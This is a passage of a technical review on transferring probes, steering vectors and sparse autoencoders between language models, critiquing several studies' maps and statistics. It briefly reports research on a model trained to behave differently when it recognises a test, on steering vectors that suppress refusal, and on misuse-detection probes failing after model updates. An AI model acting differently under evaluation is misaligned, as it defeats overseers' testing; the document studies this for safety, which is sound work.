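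For example, suppose B stores A's first coordinate at twice the size and its second at half the size, so that $M = \mathrm{diag}(2, 0.5)$ and $N = \mathrm{diag}(0.5, 2)$, with no offsets. The vector $(1, 1)$ becomes $(2, 0.5)$ if it is a steering vector and $(0.5, 2)$ if it is a probe. The cosine similarity between the two results is only $2/4.25 = 0.47$, but adding the steering vector still raises the probe's score by the same amount, which is $1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1 = 2$ in A and $0.5 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 0.5 = 2$ in B.

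Using the steering rule for the probe would change what it measures. An activation $(x_1, x_2)$ in A corresponds to $(2x_1, 0.5x_2)$ in B. The correct probe gives this activation the score $x_1 + x_2$, as in A. The steering rule would produce the probe $(2, 0.5)$, which gives the score $4x_1 + 0.25x_2$ and so barely depends on $x_2$.

The probe and steering rules agree when the map is a rotation $R$. The reverse matrix is then $R^{-1} = R^\top$, so the probe rule gives $(R^\top)^\top w = Rw$, the same result as the steering rule. The distinction therefore doesn't matter for a Procrustes map.

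Sadeghi and Becker checked how much the choice of rule matters by carrying probes for truthfulness and sentiment between all three of their models. The table gives the share of the native probe's above-chance AUROC that the carried probe keeps:

| Target | Probe rule | Steering rule | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama or Qwen (8 cases) | 81–91% | 62–87% | 80–95% |
| Gemma (4 cases) | 86–91% | −10–17% | 57–90% |

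Under the steering rule, the probes perform at roughly chance level in Gemma, probably because Gemma's activations vary enormously along directions that have little to do with either concept. The forward map is fitted to predict those directions too, so its output has large components along them, and a probe with such components mostly measures irrelevant variation. Applying the probe rule to steering vectors does as much damage. Gemma's steering vectors have almost no effect in Llama and Qwen under that rule, but work reasonably well under the steering rule.

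The Procrustes map does about as well as the probe rule in ten of the twelve cases. It clearly fails in the other two, where sentiment probes are carried into Gemma. For many probes, a rotation seems to be enough, although Sadeghi and Becker did not try steering with one.

### Carrying a whole SAE

An SAE contains both kinds of object, because its encoder reads from the activation as a probe does and its decoder adds vectors together. To apply A's SAE to B, we can map B's activation into A, run the SAE there and map the reconstruction back. Everything outside the activation function $\sigma$ is affine, so the three steps merge into one new SAE with the weights

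$$W_{enc}' = W_{enc} N, \qquad b_{enc}' = W_{enc}\,c + b_{enc}$$

$$W_{dec}' = M W_{dec}, \qquad b_{dec}' = M b_{dec} + b$$

The encoder rows follow the probe rule and the decoder columns follow the steering rule. The matrices change the directions, and the offsets affect only the biases. A JumpReLU SAE's thresholds stay the same because each latent's value keeps the scale it had in A.

The formulas require an SAE that works on raw activations. Existing SAEs for GPT-2 first normalise each activation, which is not an affine operation, so Chen and colleagues trained their own.

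### What Chen and colleagues found

They tested three pairs of models: Pythia-70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They train the two maps together, on the loss

$$\begin{aligned} L = {} & \mathrm{MSE}(M h_A + b,\; h_B) + \mathrm{MSE}(N h_B + c,\; h_A) \\ & + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(N(M h_A + b) + c,\; h_A\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(M(N h_B + c) + b,\; h_B\big) \end{aligned}$$

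where MSE is the mean squared error. The last two terms penalise maps that don't undo each other. (Here $\alpha$ is the weight of that penalty, which they set to 1.) This is important for SAEs because even a perfect SAE can only return what survives the trip from B to A and back.

The first test is *model stitching*, which runs one model up to the chosen layer, maps the activation into the other model and runs that model's remaining layers. Stitching GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium gives a loss of 3.08, about the same as GPT-2 small alone (3.07) but worse than GPT-2 medium alone (2.77). Stitching Gemma 2B into 9B gives 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). Chen and colleagues describe the results as close to the original performance, which is fair for GPT-2 but somewhat overstates the Gemma result.

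Good stitching is also weak evidence that two models represent the same things. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu successfully stitched image classifiers to models trained for different tasks on other kinds of data, and even to clustered random noise. Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by fitting their maps to the target model's real activations on the same text.

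#### Transferred SAEs need more training

Without further training, the transferred SAEs work much less well than the originals do in their own models:

| Transfer | Explained variance, original → transferred | Loss added, original → transferred | Loss added by the round trip alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M → 160M | 83% → 48% | 0.36 → 2.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 89% → 61% | 0.08 → 0.96 | 0.04 |
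| Gemma 2 2B → 9B | 79% → 58% | 0.50 → 0.85 | 0.30 |

Chen and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that the transferred SAE can't use all of the larger model's dimensions. Activations have 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in 9B, so the encoder and decoder vectors transferred from 2B lie in a subspace of at most 2,304 dimensions.

The last column of the table suggests that this matters more in some models than in others. In Gemma, the loss from the round trip and the loss from the SAE in its own model add up to 0.80, almost all of the transferred SAE's 0.85. In GPT-2, they add up to only 0.12, compared with 0.96. The mapped activations evidently differ somewhat from GPT-2 small's own, because its loss is 3.35 instead of 3.07 when it continues from them. The forward map can undo such distortions only if the SAE in between preserves them, which it may not do because it learned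 to reconstruct real activations.

The transferred weights are more useful as a starting point. An SAE for Pythia-160M that started from them reached about 90 per cent explained variance with 30 to 50 per cent less compute than one that started from random weights. This comparison counts the compute used to fit the maps, which was about 1 per cent of a full SAE training run. Results were similar on GPT-2 medium, but Chen and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on Gemma.

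The transfer saves compute only if the smaller model's SAE already exists. Chen and colleagues estimate that a full training run takes $8.2 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations for Pythia-70M and $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ for Pythia-160M. Halving the second figure saves $6 \times 10^{16}$ operations, fewer than it takes to train the first SAE. The estimates also leave out the compute needed to run both models and collect their activations. With small dictionaries, fitting the maps can take more compute than it saves.

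The head start from the transferred weights seems to shrink as training goes on. In rough fits for Pythia, loss scales as compute to the power −0.14 from the transferred start and −0.16 from a random one. For GPT-2, the exponents are −0.10 and −0.15. Latents that never activate in the old SAE also tend to stay inactive in the new one. But the decoder vectors turn less during training than from a random start, so an old label is more likely to still be right. Chen and colleagues did not compare the labels before and after training.

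#### Probes

The probe experiments transferred classifiers from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M on eight datasets. Each classifier used between 1 and 50 latents of the Pythia-70M SAE, chosen because their average activation differed most between the two classes. With the old classifier, the transferred latents did clearly better than random latents on all the datasets except those about programming languages and human languages. Retraining only the classifier on the transferred latents brought accuracy almost up to that of a native SAE, including on those datasets. The transferred latents therefore still contained the information needed for classification, but the classifier's old weights and threshold no longer fit them.

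Probes that read the activation directly did better. Without retraining, a probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate on activations mapped down from Pythia-160M as a probe trained on Pythia-160M.

#### Steering the language of a response

For steering, Chen and colleagues made vectors that cause the Gemma models to answer in another language. They subtracted the average activation on English tokens from the average on the other language's tokens, using parallel sentences from the European Parliament, and scaled the result to length one. At each token they then set the activation's component along this vector $v$ to its average value on the target language, $\bar{z}$:

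$$h' = h + (\bar{z} - v^\top h)\,v$$

They carried $v$ over with the steering rule but measured $\bar{z}$ again in the new model. Measuring it requires text in the target language, so the experiment tests the map but doesn't save much work. The table shows the percentage of answers to 163 prompts that were in the target language, for eight of the twenty languages. None of the prompts asked for that language.

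| Language | 2B, native vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, native vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vectors tend to transfer either almost completely or hardly at all. They work best for languages common in the web text used to fit the maps, which suggests that the maps cause many of the failures. Averaged over all twenty languages, the native vectors succeed 54 per cent of the time in the 2B model and the carried ones 29 per cent.

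The comparison is less reliable in the 9B model. Its native vectors score 9 per cent or less for nine alphabetically consecutive languages, from French to Romanian. The carried French vector works well there, so the model can answer in French. A fault in that part of the experiment seems more likely than nine weak vectors in a row. The overall average for 9B therefore makes the carried vectors look closer to the native ones than they probably are.

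Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well between the chat versions of the two models, especially from 2B to 9B. Those for upper and lower case transferred best. Chen and colleagues suspect that the chat template is to blame, because they computed these vectors at the last token of the prompt, after special tokens that never occur in the web text used to fit the map. Some of the vectors also came from only about ten pairs of examples, so they were noisy even before the transfer.

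#### Which features transfer

For each latent, Chen and colleagues also multiplied its activation by its decoder vector's direct contribution to the score of the token that came next. They then correlated these products between the original and transferred SAEs. A high correlation means that the latent pushes the two models towards the same next tokens on the same text. They did not remove the latents to see what changed, so this evidence is only correlational.

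To separate grammar from meaning, they had a language model rewrite each sentence five times with the same structure but unrelated content. They called a latent *structural* if it was active on all six versions, and *semantic* otherwise. For example, a latent for the last comma in a list is structural, and one for food is semantic. The method makes some mistakes, such as counting a latent for the word "But" as structural if all six versions begin with it.

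Structural latents transferred fairly consistently. Many semantic latents transferred very well, but many others transferred very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the larger model may use its extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings. They also point to a simpler cause. Structural latents are active more often, so errors in them add more to the loss, and training preserves their directions first.

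A few latents with a known function kept that function after transfer. Two latents in GPT-2 small write almost entirely to directions that the output layer nearly ignores, which is typical of features that regulate how confident a model is. Both still did so in GPT-2 medium. Another latent in GPT-2 small switches off an attention head, one of the components that copy information between tokens, by directing its attention to the beginning-of-text token. In GPT-2 medium, it had the same effect on one head but the opposite effect on another, so a transferred latent can keep its function and still have new side effects.

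### What a linear map cannot do

A map returns a vector for every direction, even if the target model has no such feature. In that case, $M\delta$ is either close to zero or points to something that merely tends to accompany the concept in the fitting text. Both groups scale a transferred steering vector to length one before using it, which hides the warning a very short $M\delta$ would give. A useful check would be to compare $\lVert M\delta \rVert / \lVert \delta \rVert$ with the same ratio for directions known to transfer well. The map also can't add latents to the old dictionary, so a transferred SAE has none for concepts that only the new model represents.

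A linear map also can't reproduce a nonlinear relation. Suppose A has a coordinate $x$ that runs from −1 for the distant past to 1 for the distant future, while B represents only the distance from the present, $|x|$. A's value fully determines B's, but if past and future are equally common in the text, $x$ and $|x|$ are uncorrelated and the best linear map ignores $x$. It is unclear how often this happens in real models. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, rely on affine maps for steering, but they mention another study that mainly used a nonlinear network and had mixed or negative results with affine maps.

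The most common problem is probably that ridge regression shrinks rare directions too much. It multiplies the true slope along a direction by $s/(s + \alpha)$, where $s$ is the sum of the squared source activations along that direction and $\alpha$ is the ridge penalty. This holds exactly for directions in which the source activations vary independently. If $\alpha = 100$ and the true map leaves everything unchanged, a vector's component along a common direction with $s = 10{,}000$ keeps 99 per cent of its length, while its component along a rare direction with $s = 10$ keeps 9 per cent. A steering vector $(1, 1)$ along these two directions becomes $(0.99, 0.09)$, which is about 40 degrees off, and rescaling it to the right length would not correct the angle.

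An average measure of fit can hide a poor fit on the text that matters for an artefact. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explain 48 to 70 per cent of the variance in the target's activations on new neutral text, but only 13 to 47 per cent on the questions and reviews that their probes are about. If an artefact works less well after it is carried over, part of the loss may therefore come from the map rather than from a difference between the models.

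Adding unlabelled text about the concept to the fitting set should help, as should adding conversations in the chat template when the targets are chat models. A map fitted on the same two groups of examples that produced the steering vector can learn how those groups differ in the target, so it may work well without showing that the models represent the concept in corresponding ways. That is acceptable if the aim is only a working vector, but a test on separate text is still necessary.

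## Do transferred steering vectors still change behaviour as intended?

A ported probe works if the target model's activations contain the information it reads, but a ported steering vector also needs the target's later layers to turn the added direction into the intended behaviour. Porting is easiest when the target was trained from the source model and still uses the same activation coordinates, because the vector then needs no map between the two models.

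### Reusing a vector within one lineage

In an early example, Rimsky and colleagues steered the chat version of Llama 2 with vectors made from the base version. In OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, vectors from a base model's SAE also steered the chat version of GPT-4o and its fine-tuned copies. Reuse can also work in the other direction. Kassem and colleagues took the cake latent from a fine-tuned model and used it to steer the original.

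A harder test is to train the model further on the behaviour that the vector controls. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognises a test, then steered it with a vector made from the model before that training. The old vector still made the trained model act as if it were deployed. This is useful for safety testing, because a vector from an earlier version can't reflect anything the later training taught the model about tests.

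Steering vectors could plausibly be reused unchanged after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the weights so little. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from token embeddings in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*. They computed the cosine similarity between every pair of embeddings for 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlated these similarities between models. The correlation between base and chat versions of Llama 3 was always close to 1. However, they measured only the embeddings at the model's input and output, not how the layers in between respond to steering.

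*PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call external tools, includes a different kind of reuse. It labels examples using the behaviour of a quantised copy, then uses those labels to guide the intervention in the full-precision original. Reusing the labels could save work if labelling means running a model on many long tasks.

### Mapping vectors through the vocabulary

Transferring a steering vector between models of different sizes requires a map, even within one family. Lee and colleagues derive this map from the output vocabulary. A language model's last step gives each token $i$ the score $u_i^\top h$, where $h$ is the final activation and $u_i$ is the token's *unembedding vector*. Adding $u_i$ to the final activation makes token $i$ more likely. Adding it at an earlier layer has some of the same effect, because the residual stream carries it to the final layer.

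Lee and colleagues use least squares on 100,000 tokens to fit a matrix $A$ that maps each token's unembedding vector in the source model to the same token's vector in the target. They then steer the target with $Av$, where $v$ is the source's steering vector. Fitting $A$ requires only the two models' weights and a shared tokeniser, without running either model on text. LM-Steer, a 2023 method, had already transferred steering between models using their word vectors.

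The main test used vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a preference for immediate rewards. Each question has two possible answers, and the score is the probability that the model picks the one showing the behaviour. Lee and colleagues shuffle the order of the answers, so a vector can't raise the score just by favouring the letter "a". In most cases, vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 changed the 8B model's choices much as its own vectors did.

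A second experiment tested whether subtracting a toxicity vector makes GPT-2 models less toxic, using 1,199 prompts that tend to draw toxic text. Most vectors from models of other sizes worked about as well as the model's own. Neither experiment included random vectors for comparison, which matters especially for toxicity because a vector that damages the model's writing could also lower the toxicity score.

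There is also a problem with the method in theory. An unembedding vector turns an activation into a score, so it behaves like a probe. Suppose the two models' activations are related by $h_B = M h_A$. Every token keeps its score only if

$$u_i^B = (M^\top)^{-1} u_i^A$$

The matrix $A$ is therefore an estimate of $(M^\top)^{-1}$, which is the right map for probes, but steering vectors have to be mapped with $M$. Up to a scale factor, $(M^\top)^{-1}$ and $M$ are equal only if $M$ is a rotation.

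Something close to a rotation seems to relate the models in these tests. The similarities between tokens correlate strongly across sizes of GPT-2, and across sizes of Llama 3 when computed from the unembedding vectors. They correlate poorly across sizes of Gemma 2, for which Lee and colleagues report no steering results. Anyone who wants to use this method can compute the correlation first.

In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, steering vectors transferred between Llama and Qwen with the probe rule kept 39 to 85 per cent of the native vector's effect, compared with 54 to 93 per cent with the steering rule.

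### An offset that should cancel

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* proposes that an affine map relates the activations of any two models with the same tokeniser and training data. Bello and colleagues fitted their maps on ten million tokens of the Pile, adding conversations for chat models, and tested them mainly on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2.

To carry a steering vector $v$, the paper gives the formula

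$$\tilde{v} = A v + p$$

where $A$ is the map's matrix and $p$ its offset. This is the formula for predicting an activation. The steering rule has no offset, and adding one pushes every carried vector partly in the same direction.

The error could be large. Suppose $Av = (1, 0)$ and $p = (0, 3)$. The formula gives $(1, 3)$, which is 72 degrees away from the correct direction. For the opposite vector, $-v$, which should have the opposite effect, the formula gives $(-1, 3)$, only 37 degrees from the first result. A vector for more refusal and one for less refusal would then push the model in mostly the same direction. If $p$ is short compared with $Av$, the error is small. Steering with $p$ alone would show how much of the effect comes from the offset.

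A vector that suppresses refusal had the same effect on harmful requests as the target model's own vector, whether it was transferred from the 2B model to the 9B model or from 9B to 2B. However, each point on these curves averages only 15 samples, and Bello and colleagues chose layers where steering already worked in both models.

They also used a set of two-choice questions, each with one answer marked positive and the other negative, and scored how strongly the model prefers the positive one. Across questions, scores under the native vector correlated highly with scores under the carried vector. This is weak evidence that the vectors have the same effect, because the model's scores differ between questions even without steering. At strength zero the correlation is 1 whatever the vectors are, and it stays high as long as steering changes the scores by less than they already differ between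 questions. Correlating the changes in score that each vector causes would be a better test.

The paper's evidence from SAEs is weaker still. Bello and colleagues use a linear map to predict the 2B dictionary's 16,384 decoder vectors from those of the 9B dictionary, and report a total error of about 114. If each decoder vector has length one, as is usual, the squared error is 79 per cent of the total squared length. But a regression on 3,584 unrelated predictors would leave about 78 per cent ($1 - 3{,}584/16{,}384$). The fit is therefore no better than chance, which is what we'd expect, because latents with the same index in the two dictionaries are unrelated. The random matrices in the paper's comparison gave much larger errors, perhaps because their entries were larger.

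*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) is the study mentioned earlier that used a mainly nonlinear map. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's team trained the map on the same data that produced the steering vectors, which makes success weaker evidence that the two models represent the concept in corresponding ways.

### Llama, Qwen and Gemma at an equal side effect

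Sadeghi and Becker provide the most careful comparison of ported probes and ported steering vectors. They port both between Llama, Qwen and Gemma using the ridge maps described earlier, and compare each with the target model's native version.

For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in the log-likelihood gap between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, the model reads the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect is the change in the log-odds of positive words, such as "great", against negative ones, such as "terrible". Either effect can be positive even if the model's answer stays the same.

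A stronger push usually has a larger effect, so a fair comparison has to fix the strength somehow. Adding vectors of equal length isn't enough, because one direction may disturb the model far more than another. Sadeghi and Becker instead fix the *side effect* on a set $N$ of 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\Vert\, p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

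where $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering. They read every vector's effect at the strength where $K$ reaches the same small budget, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats depending on the model and the concept. These are gentle pushes, so the results may not hold for the strong steering that visibly changes whole answers. Equal disturbance of neutral sentences also doesn't guarantee equal disturbance of the task.

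The table shows how much of the native version's performance each carried artefact keeps. For probes, this is the share of above-chance AUROC.

| Source → target | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
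| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Steering retains less of its original performance than probing does after transfer in 11 of the 12 cases. However, Sadeghi and Becker decided before the experiment to count retention of at least 80 per cent as strong and below 50 per cent as weak. Only truthfulness from Llama to Gemma then shows strong transfer for the probe and weak transfer for steering. Sentiment transfers strongly on both measures from Llama to Qwen and from Gemma to Qwen. The other nine cases are inconclusive because steering falls between the two thresholds. The 12 cases also aren't independent, since one oddity in Gemma affects eight of them.

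Some of the gap comes from the measure. AUROC can't exceed 1, so a good probe can lose a lot of its separation before the AUROC drops much. If scores in both classes follow normal distributions with equal variance, the distance between the class means in standard deviations is

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. An AUROC of 0.97 corresponds to a $d'$ of 2.66. If the carried probe loses a third of that, its AUROC is still about 0.90, and it keeps 84 per cent of the above-chance AUROC.

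Measured by $d'$, the carried probes keep 65 to 79 per cent of their performance. They still do better than steering in all six truthfulness cases, but in only three of the six sentiment cases. The evidence that steering transfers worse than probing is therefore fairly good for truthfulness, though it comes from only three models, and it mostly disappears for sentiment.

### Why steering may lose more than reading

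Some transfer errors weaken a steering vector but barely affect a probe. Suppose the native direction is $(1, 0)$ and the transferred one is $(1, 1)$. If activations hardly vary along the second coordinate, the transferred probe ranks texts almost perfectly. But when scaled to length one, the transferred steering vector is $(0.71, 0.71)$, so it pushes the model 29 per cent less along the concept direction than the native vector does, and also pushes it along the second coordinate.

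Sadeghi and Becker use a similar calculation to predict how well different directions steer within one model. If behaviour responds only to the component along the mean difference $\Delta\mu$, then

$$\frac{S(w)}{S(\Delta\mu)} \approx \frac{a_w}{a_{\Delta\mu}} \cos(w, \Delta\mu)$$

where $S$ is the steering effect and $a$ is the strength at which each vector uses up the side-effect budget. If a vector has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $\Delta\mu$ and the budget allows it a 20 per cent stronger push, it should have 72 per cent of the effect. In ten of the twelve cross-model cases, the carried vector has a cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.81 with the native one, so some loss is to be expected.

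The two exceptions are the sentiment vectors ported to Gemma. Their cosine similarities with Gemma's own sentiment vector are −0.17 and −0.02, yet they have about 70 per cent of its effect. Gemma's own vector is a poor reference. Its AUROC as a probe is only 0.63, so most of its length probably lies along directions unrelated to sentiment. A low cosine similarity with the target model's own vector is therefore not enough reason to reject a ported one.

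Steering also depends more on the layer than probing does. In Gemma, the best truthfulness probe has an AUROC of 0.968 at layer 21 and 0.964 at layer 27, but the effect of the native steering vector drops from 0.56 to 0.05 nats between the same layers. The side-effect budget differs somewhat between layers, but that can hardly explain a drop this large. Once later layers have used the information to choose an answer, a probe can still read it even though changing it no longer affects the answer. If a map pairs two layers at slightly different stages of this process, a transferred probe may work as well as before, while a transferred steering vector may lose most of its effect.

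The map itself may also be part of the problem, because Sadeghi and Becker fit it on neutral text. It explains less of the variance on truthfulness texts (13 to 26 per cent) than on sentiment texts (23 to 47 per cent), and steering transfers worse for truthfulness. But of the six maps, the one from Llama to Gemma fits the truthfulness texts best and gives the weakest steering, so fit can't be the whole explanation.

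The risk may be greater for safety-related vectors. *PRISM* reduces each model's activations to their top $k$ principal components, then fits a map from the smaller model to the larger one on benign inputs only. This map drops any part of a steering vector that lies outside the smaller model's $k$ components. A direction that matters mainly on harmful requests could easily be lost, because activations vary little along it on benign text. Using fewer components reduces noise, so the choice of $k$ has to balance noise against this loss.

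The type of vector also matters. Sadeghi and Becker compare directions of the form

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

which run from a covariance-corrected probe at small $\lambda$ to the plain mean difference at large $\lambda$. Even within one model, the best truthfulness probe steers only 21 to 64 per cent as well as the mean difference. When they carry a direction close to the source's best probe into another model with the steering rule, it has 15 to 56 per cent of the effect of the target's mean difference. Someone who ports a probe and then steers with it may blame the port for a weakness that the probe had from the start.

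### Rotating word vectors between models

Sadeghi and Becker tried a rotation only for probes. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, use one for steering, with vectors that come from the model's own gradients instead of labelled examples. They build on the *Jacobian lens* of Gurnee and colleagues, which measures how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer $L$:

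$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{p' \ge p} \frac{\partial h_{L,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\right], \qquad v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t$$

Here $p$ is the token position where the change happens, $p'$ runs over that position and all later ones, and the average is over positions and texts. The vector $v_t$ is the direction at layer $\ell$ that most increases the score of the word $t$ at the current position or later. Unlike an unembedding vector, it accounts for the layers between $\ell$ and the output.

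Murphy and Brostow fit an orthogonal Procrustes map on 6,000 words and test it on 300 others, for 56 ordered pairs of base models from different families. They examine how each transferred vector changes the probabilities of 2,499 other words. For example, pushing a model towards "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburettor". The table gives the average rank correlation between these changes and those that the target model's own vector produces.

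| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Ridge regression on plain unembedding vectors | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on mismatched words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The third row is also a rough check on Lee and colleagues' approach. In the middle and late layers, unembedding vectors are only somewhat less effective than Jacobian lens vectors. But at 20 to 33 per cent of the model's depth, their correlation is 0.44 to 0.48, compared with about 0.85 for the others. Mapping through the vocabulary is therefore a poor choice for vectors that act in early layers.

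The rotation reaches 92 per cent of the ridge map's correlation, which Murphy and Brostow describe as recovering 92 per cent of its steering capability. That figure is easy to misread because it compares two ported vectors with each other. A correlation also measures only the pattern of the changes, not their size.

The difference between these comparisons is clearest in an image classifier that was never trained on text. A rotated word vector from a language model raises the matching class by 3.1 nats relative to the others. When the rotation is fitted on mismatched names, the increase is only 0.06 nats. The rotated vector has 84 per cent of the ridge map's effect, but only 23 per cent of the effect of the classifier's own vector, which raises the class by 13.5 nats.

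Murphy and Brostow also test transfer to Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. They subtract the vector for "dog" from the vector for "elephant" in a text-only Llama model, rotate the result, and add it to Qwen's activations for a photo of a dog. Qwen then reports an elephant. Across 24 pairs of objects and four language models, this works 87 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for Qwen's own vectors. When they add the vector to only half of a picture of two dogs, Qwen usually reports the new object only in that half.

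In a control with a plain grey image, the vector still makes Qwen name the new object 26 per cent of the time. This complicates the claim that the vector changes what the model sees, because some of the effect comes from making the word more likely whatever the image shows, although the picture clearly affects the result too.

Porting these vectors saves no work, because the same calculation can be run on the target model to get its own vectors. The ported vectors are useful as evidence that a rotation can carry steering between separately trained models. The main tests use single-token words, so it is unclear whether this also holds for concepts such as refusal or honesty.

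### Telling a porting loss from a weak vector

Native steering vectors are unreliable too, so a weak ported vector doesn't by itself show that porting failed. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the truthfulness test in Gemma after removing the instruction to answer literally and replacing the space between question and answer with a line break. The native vector's effect dropped from 0.56 to 0.19 nats. Even a perfect port tested on the new prompt would seem to have lost two-thirds of its effect if it were compared with the native result on the original prompt. A weak native vector can also make porting look more successful than it was. Chen and colleagues' native vectors for Gemma 2 9B failed on nine languages in a row, so almost any ported vector looks good in comparison.

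A comparison with the native vector has to use the same prompts, layer and measure of success. Reporting both effects as well as their ratio also helps. For example, Llama's truthfulness vector has an effect of about 0.38 nats in Qwen, which is 64 per cent of the native vector's effect there. The same vector achieves only 0.33 nats in Llama, because Qwen responds more strongly to steering for truthfulness.

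Random vectors are just as important, but most of these studies leave them out. Sadeghi and Becker include one in a further experiment on 4,000 factual questions, but not in the transfer tests for truthfulness and sentiment. They make a vector for "unknown" by subtracting the mean activation on questions a model can answer from the mean on those it can't. They then count how often steering turns an uncertain wrong answer into "I don't know". An answer counts as uncertain if the model repeats it in at most two of five further attempts and never gets the question right.

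The table gives the rise in such answers in percentage points, all at the same level of side effect. The last column is calculated from their results by subtracting the random vector's effect from those of both the transferred and native vectors.

| Source → target | Native vector | Random vector | Carried vector | Carried ÷ native | Same, after subtracting random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 30 | 9 | 12 | 40% | 14% |
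| Gemma → Qwen | 30 | 9 | 24 | 79% | 71% |
| Qwen → Llama | 44 | 7 | 13 | 30% | 17% |
| Gemma → Llama | 44 | 7 | 14 | 32% | 20% |
| Llama → Gemma | 18 | 1 | 10 | 57% | 54% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 18 | 1 | 7 | 40% | 36% |

The Llama vector seems to keep 40 per cent of its effect in Qwen, but most of that is the effect any perturbation would have on an answer the model was uncertain about. The Qwen vector also keeps 40 per cent of its effect in Gemma, and nearly all of that is specific to the vector. Probes for the same concept keep 89 to 96 per cent of their above-chance AUROC in all six cases. This contrast is the clearest sign in the data that steering transfers worse than probing. The models also differ somewhat in which questions they can't answer, so their vectors don't represent exactly the same concept.

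One random vector is the minimum control, and several would show how much their effects vary. A stricter control is to fit the map on mismatched pairs, as Murphy and Brostow do. A fully random direction can be easy to outperform, because much of its length may lie along directions in which the model's activations hardly vary. A map fitted on mismatched pairs produces vectors in the region the target model uses, but without any correspondence between concepts.

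Comparing vectors at one fixed strength can also mislead, because their ranking may reverse at another strength. On Qwen3-VL, the ridge map scores 85 per cent and the rotation 72 at the lower of two strengths. At the higher strength, the rotation reaches 87 per cent while the ridge map gets worse. To avoid favouring either map, Murphy and Brostow choose each map's strength using objects left out of the test. Researchers who measure the side effect can instead plot the steering effect against it to see whether the ported vector steers less than the native one at every level of side effect or only needs a higher strength.

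## How often do frozen probes fail after an update, and can they be repaired?

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) notes that developers already run probes on the activations of public-facing models to catch misuse. These probes are often *frozen*, meaning that they keep their old direction and threshold when developers update the model. An update can cause *drift*, where the model still represents the property the probe detects but along a different direction, or it can destroy the signal.

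### Drift and lost signal

Suppose a probe scores texts along one direction, where the means for harmful and harmless texts are 2 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 1. If the scores in each class are normally distributed, the AUROC is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) = 0.92$. The probe does not use a second, orthogonal direction, which tracks something irrelevant, such as text length, and has a standard deviation of 4.

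Now an update rotates both directions by 30 degrees. The frozen probe picks up a little less of the harm direction and a good deal of the irrelevant one, so the distance between the classes, measured in units of spread, becomes

$$d' = \frac{2\cos 30^\circ}{\sqrt{1^2\cos^2 30^\circ + 4^2\sin^2 30^\circ}} = \frac{1.73}{2.18} = 0.79$$

and the AUROC falls to 0.71. A probe refitted on the new activations would still score 0.92, because the classes are as far apart as before.

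How much a frozen probe loses depends on the spread along the irrelevant direction as well as the angle. With a spread of 1, the probe would score 0.89, and with a spread of 0.1 it would lose almost nothing.

A frozen probe would also score 0.71 if the update didn't change the directions but moved the classes to within 0.8 of each other, and refitting the probe wouldn't help in that case. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes this kind of loss in models trained to make their activations resemble a reconstruction. The training removed what the reconstruction left out, and freshly fitted probes lost accuracy too.

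### Twelve updates, four monitored properties

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the largest test of frozen probes. It covers two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and four properties of a prompt: whether it is harmful, whether it contains personal data, whether the stakes are high, and whether a model should refuse it. For refusal, Duan uses XSTest, a set of unsafe requests and safe ones that sound unsafe, such as how to kill a Python process.

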